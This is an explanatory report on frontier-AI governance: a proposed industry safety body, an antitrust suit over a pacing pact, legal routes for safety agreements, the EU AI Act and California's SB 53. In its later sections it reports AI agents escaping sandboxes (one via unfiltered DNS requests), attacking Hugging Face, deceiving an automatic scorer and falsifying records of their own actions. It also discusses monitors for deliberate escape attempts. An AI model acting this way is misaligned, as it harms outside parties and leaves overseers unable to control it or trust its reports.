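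Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now works on its safety, told Fortune that a voluntary body needs "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. The electricity industry offers a precedent. American power companies followed voluntary reliability standards for decades, and it took a blackout that hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in August 2003 to persuade Congress to provide for mandatory ones. Under the law it passed two years later, an industry body writes the standards and the federal energy regulator approves them. Companies that break them can be fined up to $1 million a day. SAFA's standards could become law in the same way, and the work already done on them would save time.

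### A fixed cost for large and small developers

More power would help SAFA enforce safety rules, but it would also make it easier for SAFA to exclude competitors. Even rules with a good purpose could have this effect, because much of the cost of following a rule is the same for small companies as for large ones.

If a rule requiring testing, audits and reports cost every frontier developer $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with $200 million would spend 10 per cent. The larger company could therefore gain an advantage over the smaller one, even if it supported the rule sincerely.

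Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, calls the largest companies "a cartel by any other name" in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. The piece appeared the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails, but he disagrees about who should write them, who can take part and whose interests they should protect.

Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the SEC gave three agencies official status without publishing criteria for others to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. The agencies earned their money from the issuers whose bonds they rated. They later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

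The SEC did approve a few other rating agencies in the 1980s and 1990s, which then merged, but the history still supports Gomez's worry about SAFA's fourth job. SAFA would repeat both mistakes if it certified only a handful of auditors by unpublished criteria and developers paid them. In 2006 Congress required clear criteria for rating agencies, and about ten now have official status, yet the original three still issue the great majority of ratings. Open rules help newcomers less when customers already trust the established names, so it would be better for SAFA to publish its criteria from the start.

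Gomez's company, Cohere, sells AI to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, and competes for some of these customers with the companies he criticises. Cohere would benefit if buyers came to see the largest developers' safety rules as self-serving, but Gomez could still be right about who should write those rules.

李 reports fears that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would find it especially hard to take part in setting the standards. Many of the safeguards that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic use depend on running the model on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Hassabis expects developers to help fix critical weaknesses discovered after release, but an open-weight developer can publish a corrected version without being able to make anyone switch to it.

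Requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its models would effectively ban open weights. But nobody can recall an open model, which is a good reason to test it more thoroughly before release. SAFA could ask for the same level of safety from developers of open and closed models and let them reach it in different ways. This would be fairer, but much harder to do if everyone writing the rules came from companies that mainly sell access to closed models.

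### Exemptions, open membership and public money

Hassabis's proposal already addresses part of the objection. Models below the frontier, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt. Any organisation could qualify as a frontier developer by building a good enough model, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. It is unclear how much of this the three companies have kept in their plan for SAFA.

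An exemption based on capability protects a small company until it becomes a serious competitor. In the example, the company with $200 million in revenue would pay nothing until its model crossed the threshold, and then $20 million a year. That may not keep it out of the market, because training a frontier model is already so expensive. If the company spent $2 billion on computing power, compliance would add only 1 per cent. Fixed costs are therefore a stronger objection to rules that apply to every developer than to rules for the frontier alone. They also matter more if the threshold is fixed, because models that cross it will become cheaper to train.

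Open membership would give newcomers some say in the rules, though how much would depend on how votes are divided. Three founders on a board of five could outvote everyone else. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes a persistent concern that public members can develop conflicts of interest and drift from the public's priorities. SAFA could also publish draft rules and answer comments, which would let a company like Cohere object to a rule before it took effect.

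Funding is the hardest part to get right. Suppose the two companies in the example shared their combined compliance bill of $40 million in proportion to revenue. Each would pay about 0.1 per cent of its revenue, or roughly $199,000 for the small company and $39.8 million for the large one. The cost would no longer keep anyone out, but SAFA would depend on the large company for 99.5 per cent of this money. If membership were voluntary, that company could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a rule.

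For this reason, the Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that only neutral, non-industry money should fund decisions about what counts as safe. AI companies would pay for testing equipment that every evaluator could use, and a separate organisation would do the evaluations. Public funding of the tests themselves would further help small developers, who could have their models tested for free. Both ideas need a government or another donor to pay, but the three companies turned to self-regulation because the government had stepped back. A law could instead require every frontier developer to pay a share, so that none could cut off SAFA's funding by resigning.

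## Buist v. Anthropic and the antitrust limits on safety agreements

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed Buist v. Anthropic in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of illegally agreeing to slow the development of their models. Three days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country.

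The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies made up the danger of AI. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, thinks AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the largest developers control its safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that any one company may slow down for safety, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They object to rivals agreeing among themselves on the pace of development.

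### The alleged pact

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer, and the favourable public responses from Altman, Musk and Hassabis that same day as acceptance. They allege that the coordination was taking shape by July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

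Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, and the next day Chris Lehane confirmed that talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been going on for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes this sequence as central to the case. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that their going ahead without a waiver shows intent.

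The request for a waiver is weaker evidence than it looks, because careful companies also ask lawyers and officials about lawful plans, especially when a mistake could be expensive. If courts treated such questions as signs of guilt, fewer companies would ask them. Altman's reply is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows OpenAI going ahead. But he was referring to "the work of providing this confidence" in safety, which doesn't have to include slowing anything down.

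The plaintiffs allege that subscribers get less for their money because the products improve more slowly than they would under competition. They want an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the proven loss. As an invented example, suppose that 50 million people pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that a slowdown made each subscription worth 10 per cent less for three months. Each subscriber has lost $6, so the total is $300 million, which the court would triple to $900 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the four companies, which could not then make the others pay a share. Because of this risk, a company's lawyers might advise against even a useful safety agreement.

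### When rivals have an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must first prove an agreement between separate companies, so even a company as large as Google does not break section 1 by slowing down on its own.

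Courts can infer an agreement without a signed document or a private conversation. In Interstate Circuit (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. Each letter named all eight, so each distributor knew the others had received the same request. They largely complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct proof that they had discussed the plan with one another. Amodei's essay was likewise an open invitation, and every rival could see that the others had received it.

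But similar behaviour alone isn't enough. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit because each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding. Plaintiffs now need facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand a company's internal records. The subscribers have the public replies and the confirmed talks, which may be enough to meet that standard.

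The plaintiffs would then have to prove what the companies agreed to. Stan notes that the complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. It relies on press reports and public statements by named executives, which the plaintiffs present as a strength, describing an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". But Amodei had proposed several things at once, and Altman's promise to admit embedded evaluators, for example, concerned inspection, not speed. The evidence against SpaceXAI looks weakest, since Lehane named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners in the talks.

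None of the four companies had commented by the day after the filing, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the claims by early December. The companies will probably argue that they discussed standards but made their own decisions about pace. Some events since September support this. OpenAI complained that it had to decide on its September pause without knowing its rivals' standards. Anthropic chose the length of its own delay and still undercut OpenAI's prices. The plaintiffs also sued only six days after Amodei's essay, too soon for a new slowdown to have had much effect on anyone's subscription. OpenAI also has a more technical defence, because its terms of use have for years required most customers to settle disputes through individual arbitration instead of class actions.

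Individual decisions are hard to distinguish from joint ones when a company's promise depends on what others do. Suppose Google publicly promised to stop at a pretraining loss of 0.70 if its three rivals did the same, and they all then made that promise. Each could call its promise individual, but a court could easily treat the promises as an offer and three acceptances. In a stag hunt, a company needs assurance that its rivals will wait, and the statements that provide it may also be evidence that proves an agreement.

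### Unlawful in itself, or unreasonable?

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court has to decide how to judge it. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement without studying their effects because they are so reliably harmful. Lawyers call these agreements illegal *per se*. They include agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, and usually agreements to produce less. If four bakers agree to bake fewer loaves so that bread costs more, they can't defend themselves by showing that bread was cheap before or that they meant well.

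The subscribers regard slower improvement as another way of producing less. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, published in his newsletter The Monopoly Problem (2026), Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading American antitrust scholar, finds that courts have generally not supported "naked" agreements to restrain innovation, meaning agreements that do nothing except reduce competition. An agreement between two companies not to compete while they build something together is not naked, because the restraint is part of a useful project.

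Hovenkamp links to a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the main American car makers of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies had presented their cooperation as a way to fight smog. They settled without admitting anything, so the court never ruled on whether such an agreement is always illegal. The case is still an awkward precedent for AI developers because it suggests that rivals may cooperate on safety so that none of them has to pay for improvements first.

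Judges are reluctant to treat an agreement as automatically illegal when they have little experience with agreements of its kind, and they have almost no experience with agreements about the pace of AI. They may therefore use the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm, usually by proving that the companies have enough market power to raise prices or hold back quality. The companies must then show that the agreement benefits competition, for example by producing something customers want. The plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would achieve the same benefit. If these steps don't settle the case, the court weighs the harm against the benefits.

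Suppose the four developers agree not to release any agent until it passes a common test for sandbox escapes. Subscribers show that the rule delays releases by a month. The developers reply that banks will not buy agents whose safety they cannot compare. The subscribers answer that publishing the results would let banks compare agents just as well, without keeping any off the market. The developers would then need to explain why publication is not enough, perhaps by arguing that an escaped agent can damage a bank that never bought it.

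The court's choice between the two methods often decides the case. In 2021 the Supreme Court cited a count by professors showing that plaintiffs had lost about 90 per cent of rule-of-reason cases since 1977 because they failed at the first step. If the subscribers proved a pact among the leading developers, they would have a somewhat easier task than most plaintiffs. But the defendants could argue that customers might switch to models from Meta, Amazon or the Chinese developers.

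### The engineers' safety defence

The most difficult precedent for a safety agreement is National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, hasty designs and to deaths in badly built structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the prediction was right. It held that nobody can defend an agreement under the rule of reason by assuming that "competition itself is unreasonable", and that engineers who wanted an exception had to ask Congress for one.

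Their argument follows the prisoner's dilemma described at the beginning. An engineer who spends less time on a design wins the contract, so every engineer cuts corners, and the public would be safer if none could. Amodei and Altman make a similar argument about AI, saying that competition puts a developer that slows down alone at a disadvantage, but they could lose in court even if they are right about the incentives.

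As a hypothetical example, suppose a safety agreement delays a better model by six months, and 50 million subscribers would each have valued the improvement at $5 a month. They lose $1.5 billion. Suppose the delay also cuts from 2 to 1 per cent the chance of an accident that would cost the public $500 billion, an expected benefit of $5 billion. The public as a whole gains $3.5 billion. A regulator or legislature could count the $5 billion, but a court that follows Professional Engineers would probably refuse to, because the benefit comes from suppressing competition.

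The developers have some room to distinguish their case. In 1978 the Court also accepted that ethical rules can regulate and promote competition, so a rule against incompetent designs might have survived where the ban on discussing fees did not. A rule that makes an AI agent less likely to hack its own customers improves the product they buy. A 1993 federal appeals court decision also helps a little. The court held that the trial judge should have given more weight to the argument that an agreement among several leading universities on how to award financial aid widened students' choices.

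These arguments work best for dangers to paying customers, and much less well for catastrophes that would mostly harm other people. Hovenkamp accepts that a sufficiently powerful threat might lead courts to depart from their usual position. No court has had to decide how to treat an agreement that plausibly reduced the risk of such a catastrophe. A judge might be unwilling to apply a rule about engineers' fees to it, but a company could not safely rely on that reluctance.

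### Steel pipes and a vote of 394 to 390

Private safety standards have a much better record in court. Hovenkamp describes about 600 private standard-setting organisations in the United States, covering everything from building materials to medical devices. American courts were very suspicious of these standards in the 1960s, but they now judge genuine ones under the rule of reason and usually approve them. In Eliason, a case about commercial refrigerators, a manufacturer challenged the organisation that had rejected its design. The court required the manufacturer to show either that the organisation had discriminated against it or that the whole scheme was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

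Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988) shows that companies can be liable for manipulating a private standards process even if they follow its rules. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. It was considering whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit did not want the competition, so they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld the steel companies' liability because courts tolerate private standards only if the process keeps members with a commercial interest from biasing the result.

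A standards organisation can be liable as well as its members. In Hydrolevel (1982), a company's representatives helped obtain a misleading statement from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that a competitor's safety device did not meet the society's code. The Supreme Court held the society liable.

If SAFA's three founders outvoted independent experts to require a safeguard that only closed models can have, an open-weight developer could cite Allied Tube. The developer's case would be weaker if SAFA had published its reasons, heard objections and given outsiders enough votes to affect the outcome. Those steps would make the barriers to entry that worry SAFA's critics less likely to create a legal problem for SAFA.

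### Incident reports, a common test and a cap

Agreements among the same four companies could carry very different legal risks. Suppose they first agree to report serious incidents to one another within three days. OpenAI tells the others that an agent escaped its sandbox through unfiltered DNS requests, and they close the same gap in their own systems. All four remain free to train and release whatever they like. They also still compete on safety, because some may fix the weakness better than others.

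Courts have long distinguished this kind of exchange from one that helps rivals coordinate. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed maple flooring makers to share average costs and details of past sales, which they also made public. In 1969 it ruled against cardboard container makers who told one another their current prices for particular customers. An incident report about a faulty sandbox resembles the flooring makers' figures. The report would be much riskier if OpenAI added that it would therefore hold back its next model until March, because Google could then delay its own model without fear of losing customers. The companies could reduce this risk by sending reports through an independent body that removed release dates and training plans.

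Now suppose the companies agree on a common test for sandbox escapes and publish the results. The antitrust risk is a little higher, because a badly chosen test can make one company's product look worse than it is. But buyers can compare products, and each company still decides what to release. If the companies also agreed not to release a model that failed, they would give up part of that freedom. Hovenkamp thinks members of a standards body may agree among themselves not to deploy or use a product that the body has identified as unsafe. The test would then have to measure safety well enough to justify keeping a product from customers.

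Punishing outsiders would raise the risk again. In Radiant Burners (1961), an industry association denied a gas burner its seal of approval, and utilities refused to supply gas to customers who used the burner. The Supreme Court let the manufacturer sue. Google sells computing power as well as AI models, so an agreement to refuse that computing power to any developer without SAFA's approval would risk the same claim.

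A cap on capability carries the most antitrust risk. Suppose all four companies promise not to train a model with a loss below 0.70 before July 2028. The cap would apply even to a company whose safeguards all work, so companies could not compete by becoming safer faster. It would also remove competition over capability, which is a large part of what subscribers pay for. A court could reasonably see the cap as an agreement to produce less, and might condemn it without hearing much about safety.

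Checking that everyone kept to the cap would be good for safety but might make the agreement look even worse in court. In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that cartels are hard to sustain when their members can cheat in secret. Embedded evaluators and comparable loss curves would make a sincere safety agreement more reliable by exposing cheating, but a plaintiff could describe them as a cartel's way of policing its members.

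The companies could lower the risk by following OpenAI's second principle and lifting the cap for any company whose monitors caught, say, 99 per cent of deliberate escape attempts. A company with better monitors could then move ahead of its rivals, so the companies would compete to make monitoring work. But if no company could meet the condition for two years, the effect on subscribers would be the same as that of a fixed cap. The companies would need evidence that 99 per cent was a reasonable requirement and had not been chosen to delay them all.

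### Standards bodies and supervised talks

Hovenkamp prefers a well-designed standards body to a private agreement on pace, mainly because he does not trust profit-maximising competitors to choose the best amount of innovation. He expects them to choose the most profitable amount, which he thinks will almost certainly be much less. This describes an ordinary cartel well, but AI companies do not bear most of the harm from a disaster. A private agreement could therefore be too slow for subscribers or too fast for everyone else, and neither group would help set its terms.

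Hovenkamp also doubts two of the alternatives. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), believes that existing law, the courts and the FTC can deal with dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp points out that such enforcement comes after the harm. He argues that if it worked well enough, there would be little need for so many organisations that set standards in advance. Legislation could also set standards in advance, but he considers the process too political and too slow for such a fast-changing technology. He would accept either a private body or a mixture of public and private participation.

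*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". Hanley and Rao want safety talks to follow set rules until the federal government provides what they consider real leadership. Their suspicion has some basis, because the law already allows most talks about sandbox failures, and a company that wants to discuss only those hardly needs an exemption. The need is much greater if the company wants to discuss release dates. But the charge doesn't apply equally to the companies, since Amodei asked for a narrow waiver and Altman said that OpenAI could start without one.

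Neither Hovenkamp nor his two opponents want the companies to settle the pace privately. They differ more over how far to trust rivals that meet with each other. A standards body gives the companies a lasting institution that can develop expertise and influence, while supervised talks can end when the problem ends.

Supervision works only if the supervisor can stop a discussion. Talks about AI incidents could have an agenda approved in advance, a full transcript, and a government lawyer who could end the meeting if somebody mentioned prices or release dates. Technical staff could attend without the people who decide when to launch products. Engineers from Google and OpenAI could then explain how their sandboxes failed, but would have less opportunity to agree on what to sell.

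America's Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president authorise voluntary agreements between competitors to deal with threats to national defence. A government official chairs the meetings and keeps a full transcript. The attorney general must find that no agreement with less effect on competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the rules have a defence against antitrust suits. The government used these powers in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An agreement to share information about AI agents that attack power grids might qualify. A general slowdown would be much harder to justify under a law meant mainly to secure supplies, and President Trump has rejected the idea of slowing down.

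### What the antitrust experts prefer

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts whether cooperation to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities should get special protection. According to its report *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most resisted a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. Some thought existing law was enough on its own. One of these wanted regulation in advance instead, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to prevent the risks themselves.

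Several experts favoured the agencies' existing procedures for advising companies. One stressed that answers should be prompt and warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that today's agencies were capable of this. At least one was open to an antitrust exemption, saying that coordination without either an exemption or guidance would be "a slippery slope".

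One expert doubted that existing law can simply distinguish good safety agreements from bad ones. This expert objected to weighing lost competition against safety at all, because Professional Engineers arguably forbids it and the agencies know little about safety. If safety could justify less competition, other social goals might too. The expert still preferred guidance to a statute, because Congress would find a statute harder to update as the technology changed. But guidance cannot authorise what the Supreme Court has forbidden, so on this view the agencies could explain how to share incident reports lawfully but could do little to make an agreement to cap capability lawful.

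The Chamber chose the experts, whom it describes as politically diverse, and quotes them anonymously. Their answers are a better guide to the range of expert opinion than to how common each view is. They also answered as antitrust specialists, and several were probably thinking more about the damage that exemptions have done in other industries than about what an uncontrolled AI system might do.

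### An exemption or an official letter

An exemption passed by Congress would protect companies most firmly, because it could prevent suits by subscribers as well as by the government. Congress had not passed one for AI safety when the subscribers sued. In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, reportedly proposed one for companies that share information about threats. A 2015 law set a precedent by protecting companies that exchanged information about cyberattacks, though Congress gave it an expiry date. Such an exemption would cover the agreement on incident reports and perhaps part of a common test, but not a cap on capability.

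Even so, existing law poses the least risk to the companies that most need reassurance about sharing information on threats. An exemption would still save them legal costs and delay, and delay matters when a warning is useful for only a few days. The danger is that "threat" could come to include a competitor's powerful new model as well as a method of attack. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

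A business review letter is quicker to change and commits the government to less. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department before they carry it out, and the department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2000, the department told an electricity research group that it had no objection to a plan for sharing information about cybersecurity. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. It can later withdraw an opinion, but it will not act against a company for what the company did in good faith while the opinion was in effect.

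Neither document would have stopped Buist v. Anthropic, because private plaintiffs can sue whatever the agencies think. A judge may find a favourable letter persuasive but does not have to follow it. The letter also protects only the plan the companies described. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had asked about a common test and then started to discuss release dates, the letter would be evidence that they knew where the limits were.

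Another law partly protects standards bodies. Since 2004, a standards body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC of its work pays only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if it is found liable. To qualify, it must have open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process. SAFA might qualify if it adopted such rules, but this protection would not cover its member companies.

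| Route | Who decides | Can subscribers still sue? | Agreement it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Congress | Not over conduct it covers | Exchange of threat information |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Yes | Incident reports or a common test |
| Advisory opinion | FTC | Yes | Incident reports or a common test |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | President, with the attorney general | Yes, but companies that follow the rules have a defence | Cooperation against threats to national defence |
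| Legal limit on capability | Congress, or an agency it empowers | Generally not over obeying the limit | Cap on capability |

European Union law covers the same companies if an agreement affects customers in Europe, and it expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding on systems that clean diesel exhaust. They and Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing the cartel, had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. An agreement can still be lawful if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. The Commission's 2023 guidelines favour standards that anyone can help write, that companies are free to ignore and that are open to all on fair terms. Under the guidelines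 on sustainability agreements, some benefits to society also count, provided that the affected customers are a substantial part of the group that benefits. That might help a safety agreement more than American law does, but companies that agreed to cap capability would still struggle to show that they had left enough competition.

### Limits ordered by the government

Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected competitors from antitrust liability when they jointly lobby the government, even for a law that would reduce competition. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore campaign together for a legal limit on capability, but they would risk violating antitrust law if they agreed to observe the limit before Congress passed it.

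Encouragement from officials does not change this. In 1940, oil companies that had schemed to support petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about it. The Supreme Court held that approval from officials gave the companies no immunity when those officials lacked the authority to grant an exemption. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic this summer to agree on standards among themselves, and later brought six companies together to sign the accord. Neither act would protect the companies if they also agreed to slow down.

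If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, each company would be obeying the law, and subscribers would have no agreement between the companies to sue over. Congress could also weigh the risk to the public against the loss to subscribers, which a court following Professional Engineers could not do. Subscribers would still wait for better models, but the companies that profit from those models would not set the length of the wait on their own.

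## Safety standards set by law in the European Union and the United States

A legislature can set a limit for competing developers when they cannot lawfully agree on one among themselves. The European Union and California passed laws for frontier developers before the incidents of 2026. Congress has not passed one, but its members had produced three serious proposals by the first week of December. Each would give the government more power over frontier models than California's law does.

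### A European code that developers helped to write

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a developer whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" has to assess and reduce that risk, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Because the Act describes these duties briefly and in general terms, the European Commission published a code of practice on 10 July 2025, with a chapter on safety and security that explains in detail how developers can meet them. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they have to obey the Act either way.

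Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the code over several drafts, with comments from more than 1,000 participants. Developers were among those who commented, and they also had separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, objected to this extra access. Developers knew their own models best, but they also had the most to gain from weak rules. Unlike the founders of SAFA, the developers did not control the final text.

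A company that signs the safety chapter has to examine at least four dangers: loss of human control, hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For each one, it defines levels of risk in advance, usually by what a model can do, and decides which levels it will accept. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. It also sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, normally before release. These requirements closely resemble what companies promised in Seoul, except that an official now reads the company's reasoning. Each company still sets its own thresholds, so one company could accept a model that another would reject.

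The code goes further than the Seoul commitments on outside evaluation. A signatory must use qualified independent evaluators as well as run its own tests, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the signatory searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while so few organisations do this work, because a developer that offered unattractive terms might find no qualified evaluator willing to accept them.

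### Who signed, and what Brussels can do

The companies that had signed the code by August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Cohere, whose chief executive later attacked the largest developers' plans for safety rules. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way, and the Commission can ask it for more information than it asks of signatories.

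The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply, so there has been little time since August 2026 for more than the early steps. Officials must also keep much of what they learn confidential, so Google may not find out how strictly the Commission applies the code to OpenAI until the Commission penalises a company.

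Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and most other serious harm within fifteen. In July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face the day after its staff linked the attack to its agents. It would have met the five-day limit if the five days were counted from when staff made that link.

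It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have had to report at all. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident". The Act's definition covers events that lead to actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. When OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May, no such harm had occurred. The Act also generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and an unreleased model carried out most of the July attack. European law is therefore least likely to cover near misses in a company's own test environment, even though reports of them could warn other developers.

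### The right to a stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

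The article was due to apply from August 2026, but European legislators postponed it because the technical standards were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts.

Whether a system counts as "high-risk" depends on what it is used for, not how capable it is. Article 14 would probably cover the AI system running a power grid in the earlier example, but probably not the agent changing suppliers' bank details, even if both ran on the same model. The article also doesn't help engineers who can press the stop button but cannot tell when they should. It does require developers to help people stay aware that they may trust a machine too much, but awareness alone may not achieve much. The Pakistani doctors who missed errors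 in ChatGPT's advice had already taken a course on this risk.

### What California requires

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. A year later he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires neither. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

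SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect model weights and respond to incidents. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessment and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. They may leave trade secrets and security details out of what they publish, but must describe the kind of information they removed.

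A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most events, including loss of control over a model, count only if they cause death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

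The attack on Hugging Face physically injured no one, so only that exception could have required OpenAI to report it. Arguably it did, because the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, and some falsified parts of the record of their own actions. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the agents were trying to fool a test, not their developer, and that the falsified records were small trials. A company that wanted to keep such an incident private could therefore make a reasonable argument for not reporting it.

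California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.0025 per cent of revenue, whereas the European maximum would be $1.2 billion. If the company could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a safeguard it had promised in its own framework, the Californian penalty for one violation would not deter it, even if the state always found out. The European maximum would, as long as the Commission caught more than about one such violation in twelve.

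SB 53 also unintentionally gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can be penalised for breaking their own frameworks. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development. It gave other reasons, mainly competition and unclear evidence, and nothing shows that the law influenced it, though the change would have reduced its legal risk.

### "Trust but verify" after one year

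In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. AI changes so quickly that governments may entrench bad rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California chose to trust companies to design their own precautions, require them to disclose the evidence, and use that evidence to write better laws later.

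Plenty of evidence has emerged in the year since California's law passed, though much of it came from incidents in which models exploited unknown software weaknesses they had found and got into outside databases. These incidents documented risks that had been hypothetical. New York and Illinois have copied the framework. But Singer and colleagues also say that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that automates AI research. Verification depends on the first two, so on their account California has so far done more to establish trust than to make verification possible.

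SB 53 does not require an outside audit or give officials a general right to test a developer's models. Suppose a developer states in its framework, and again in its quarterly summary to the emergency office, that it monitors all internal use of its models. An official can check that the two documents agree, but if a monitor is missing from one group of servers, the state will probably learn of it only from an employee. The law protects employees who report such problems, and this may turn out to be its most useful check.

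The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the same complaint about the United States as a whole, noting that safety claims still rest on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they choose. For example, readers of Anthropic's February risk report needed METR's review to learn how weakly supported it was.

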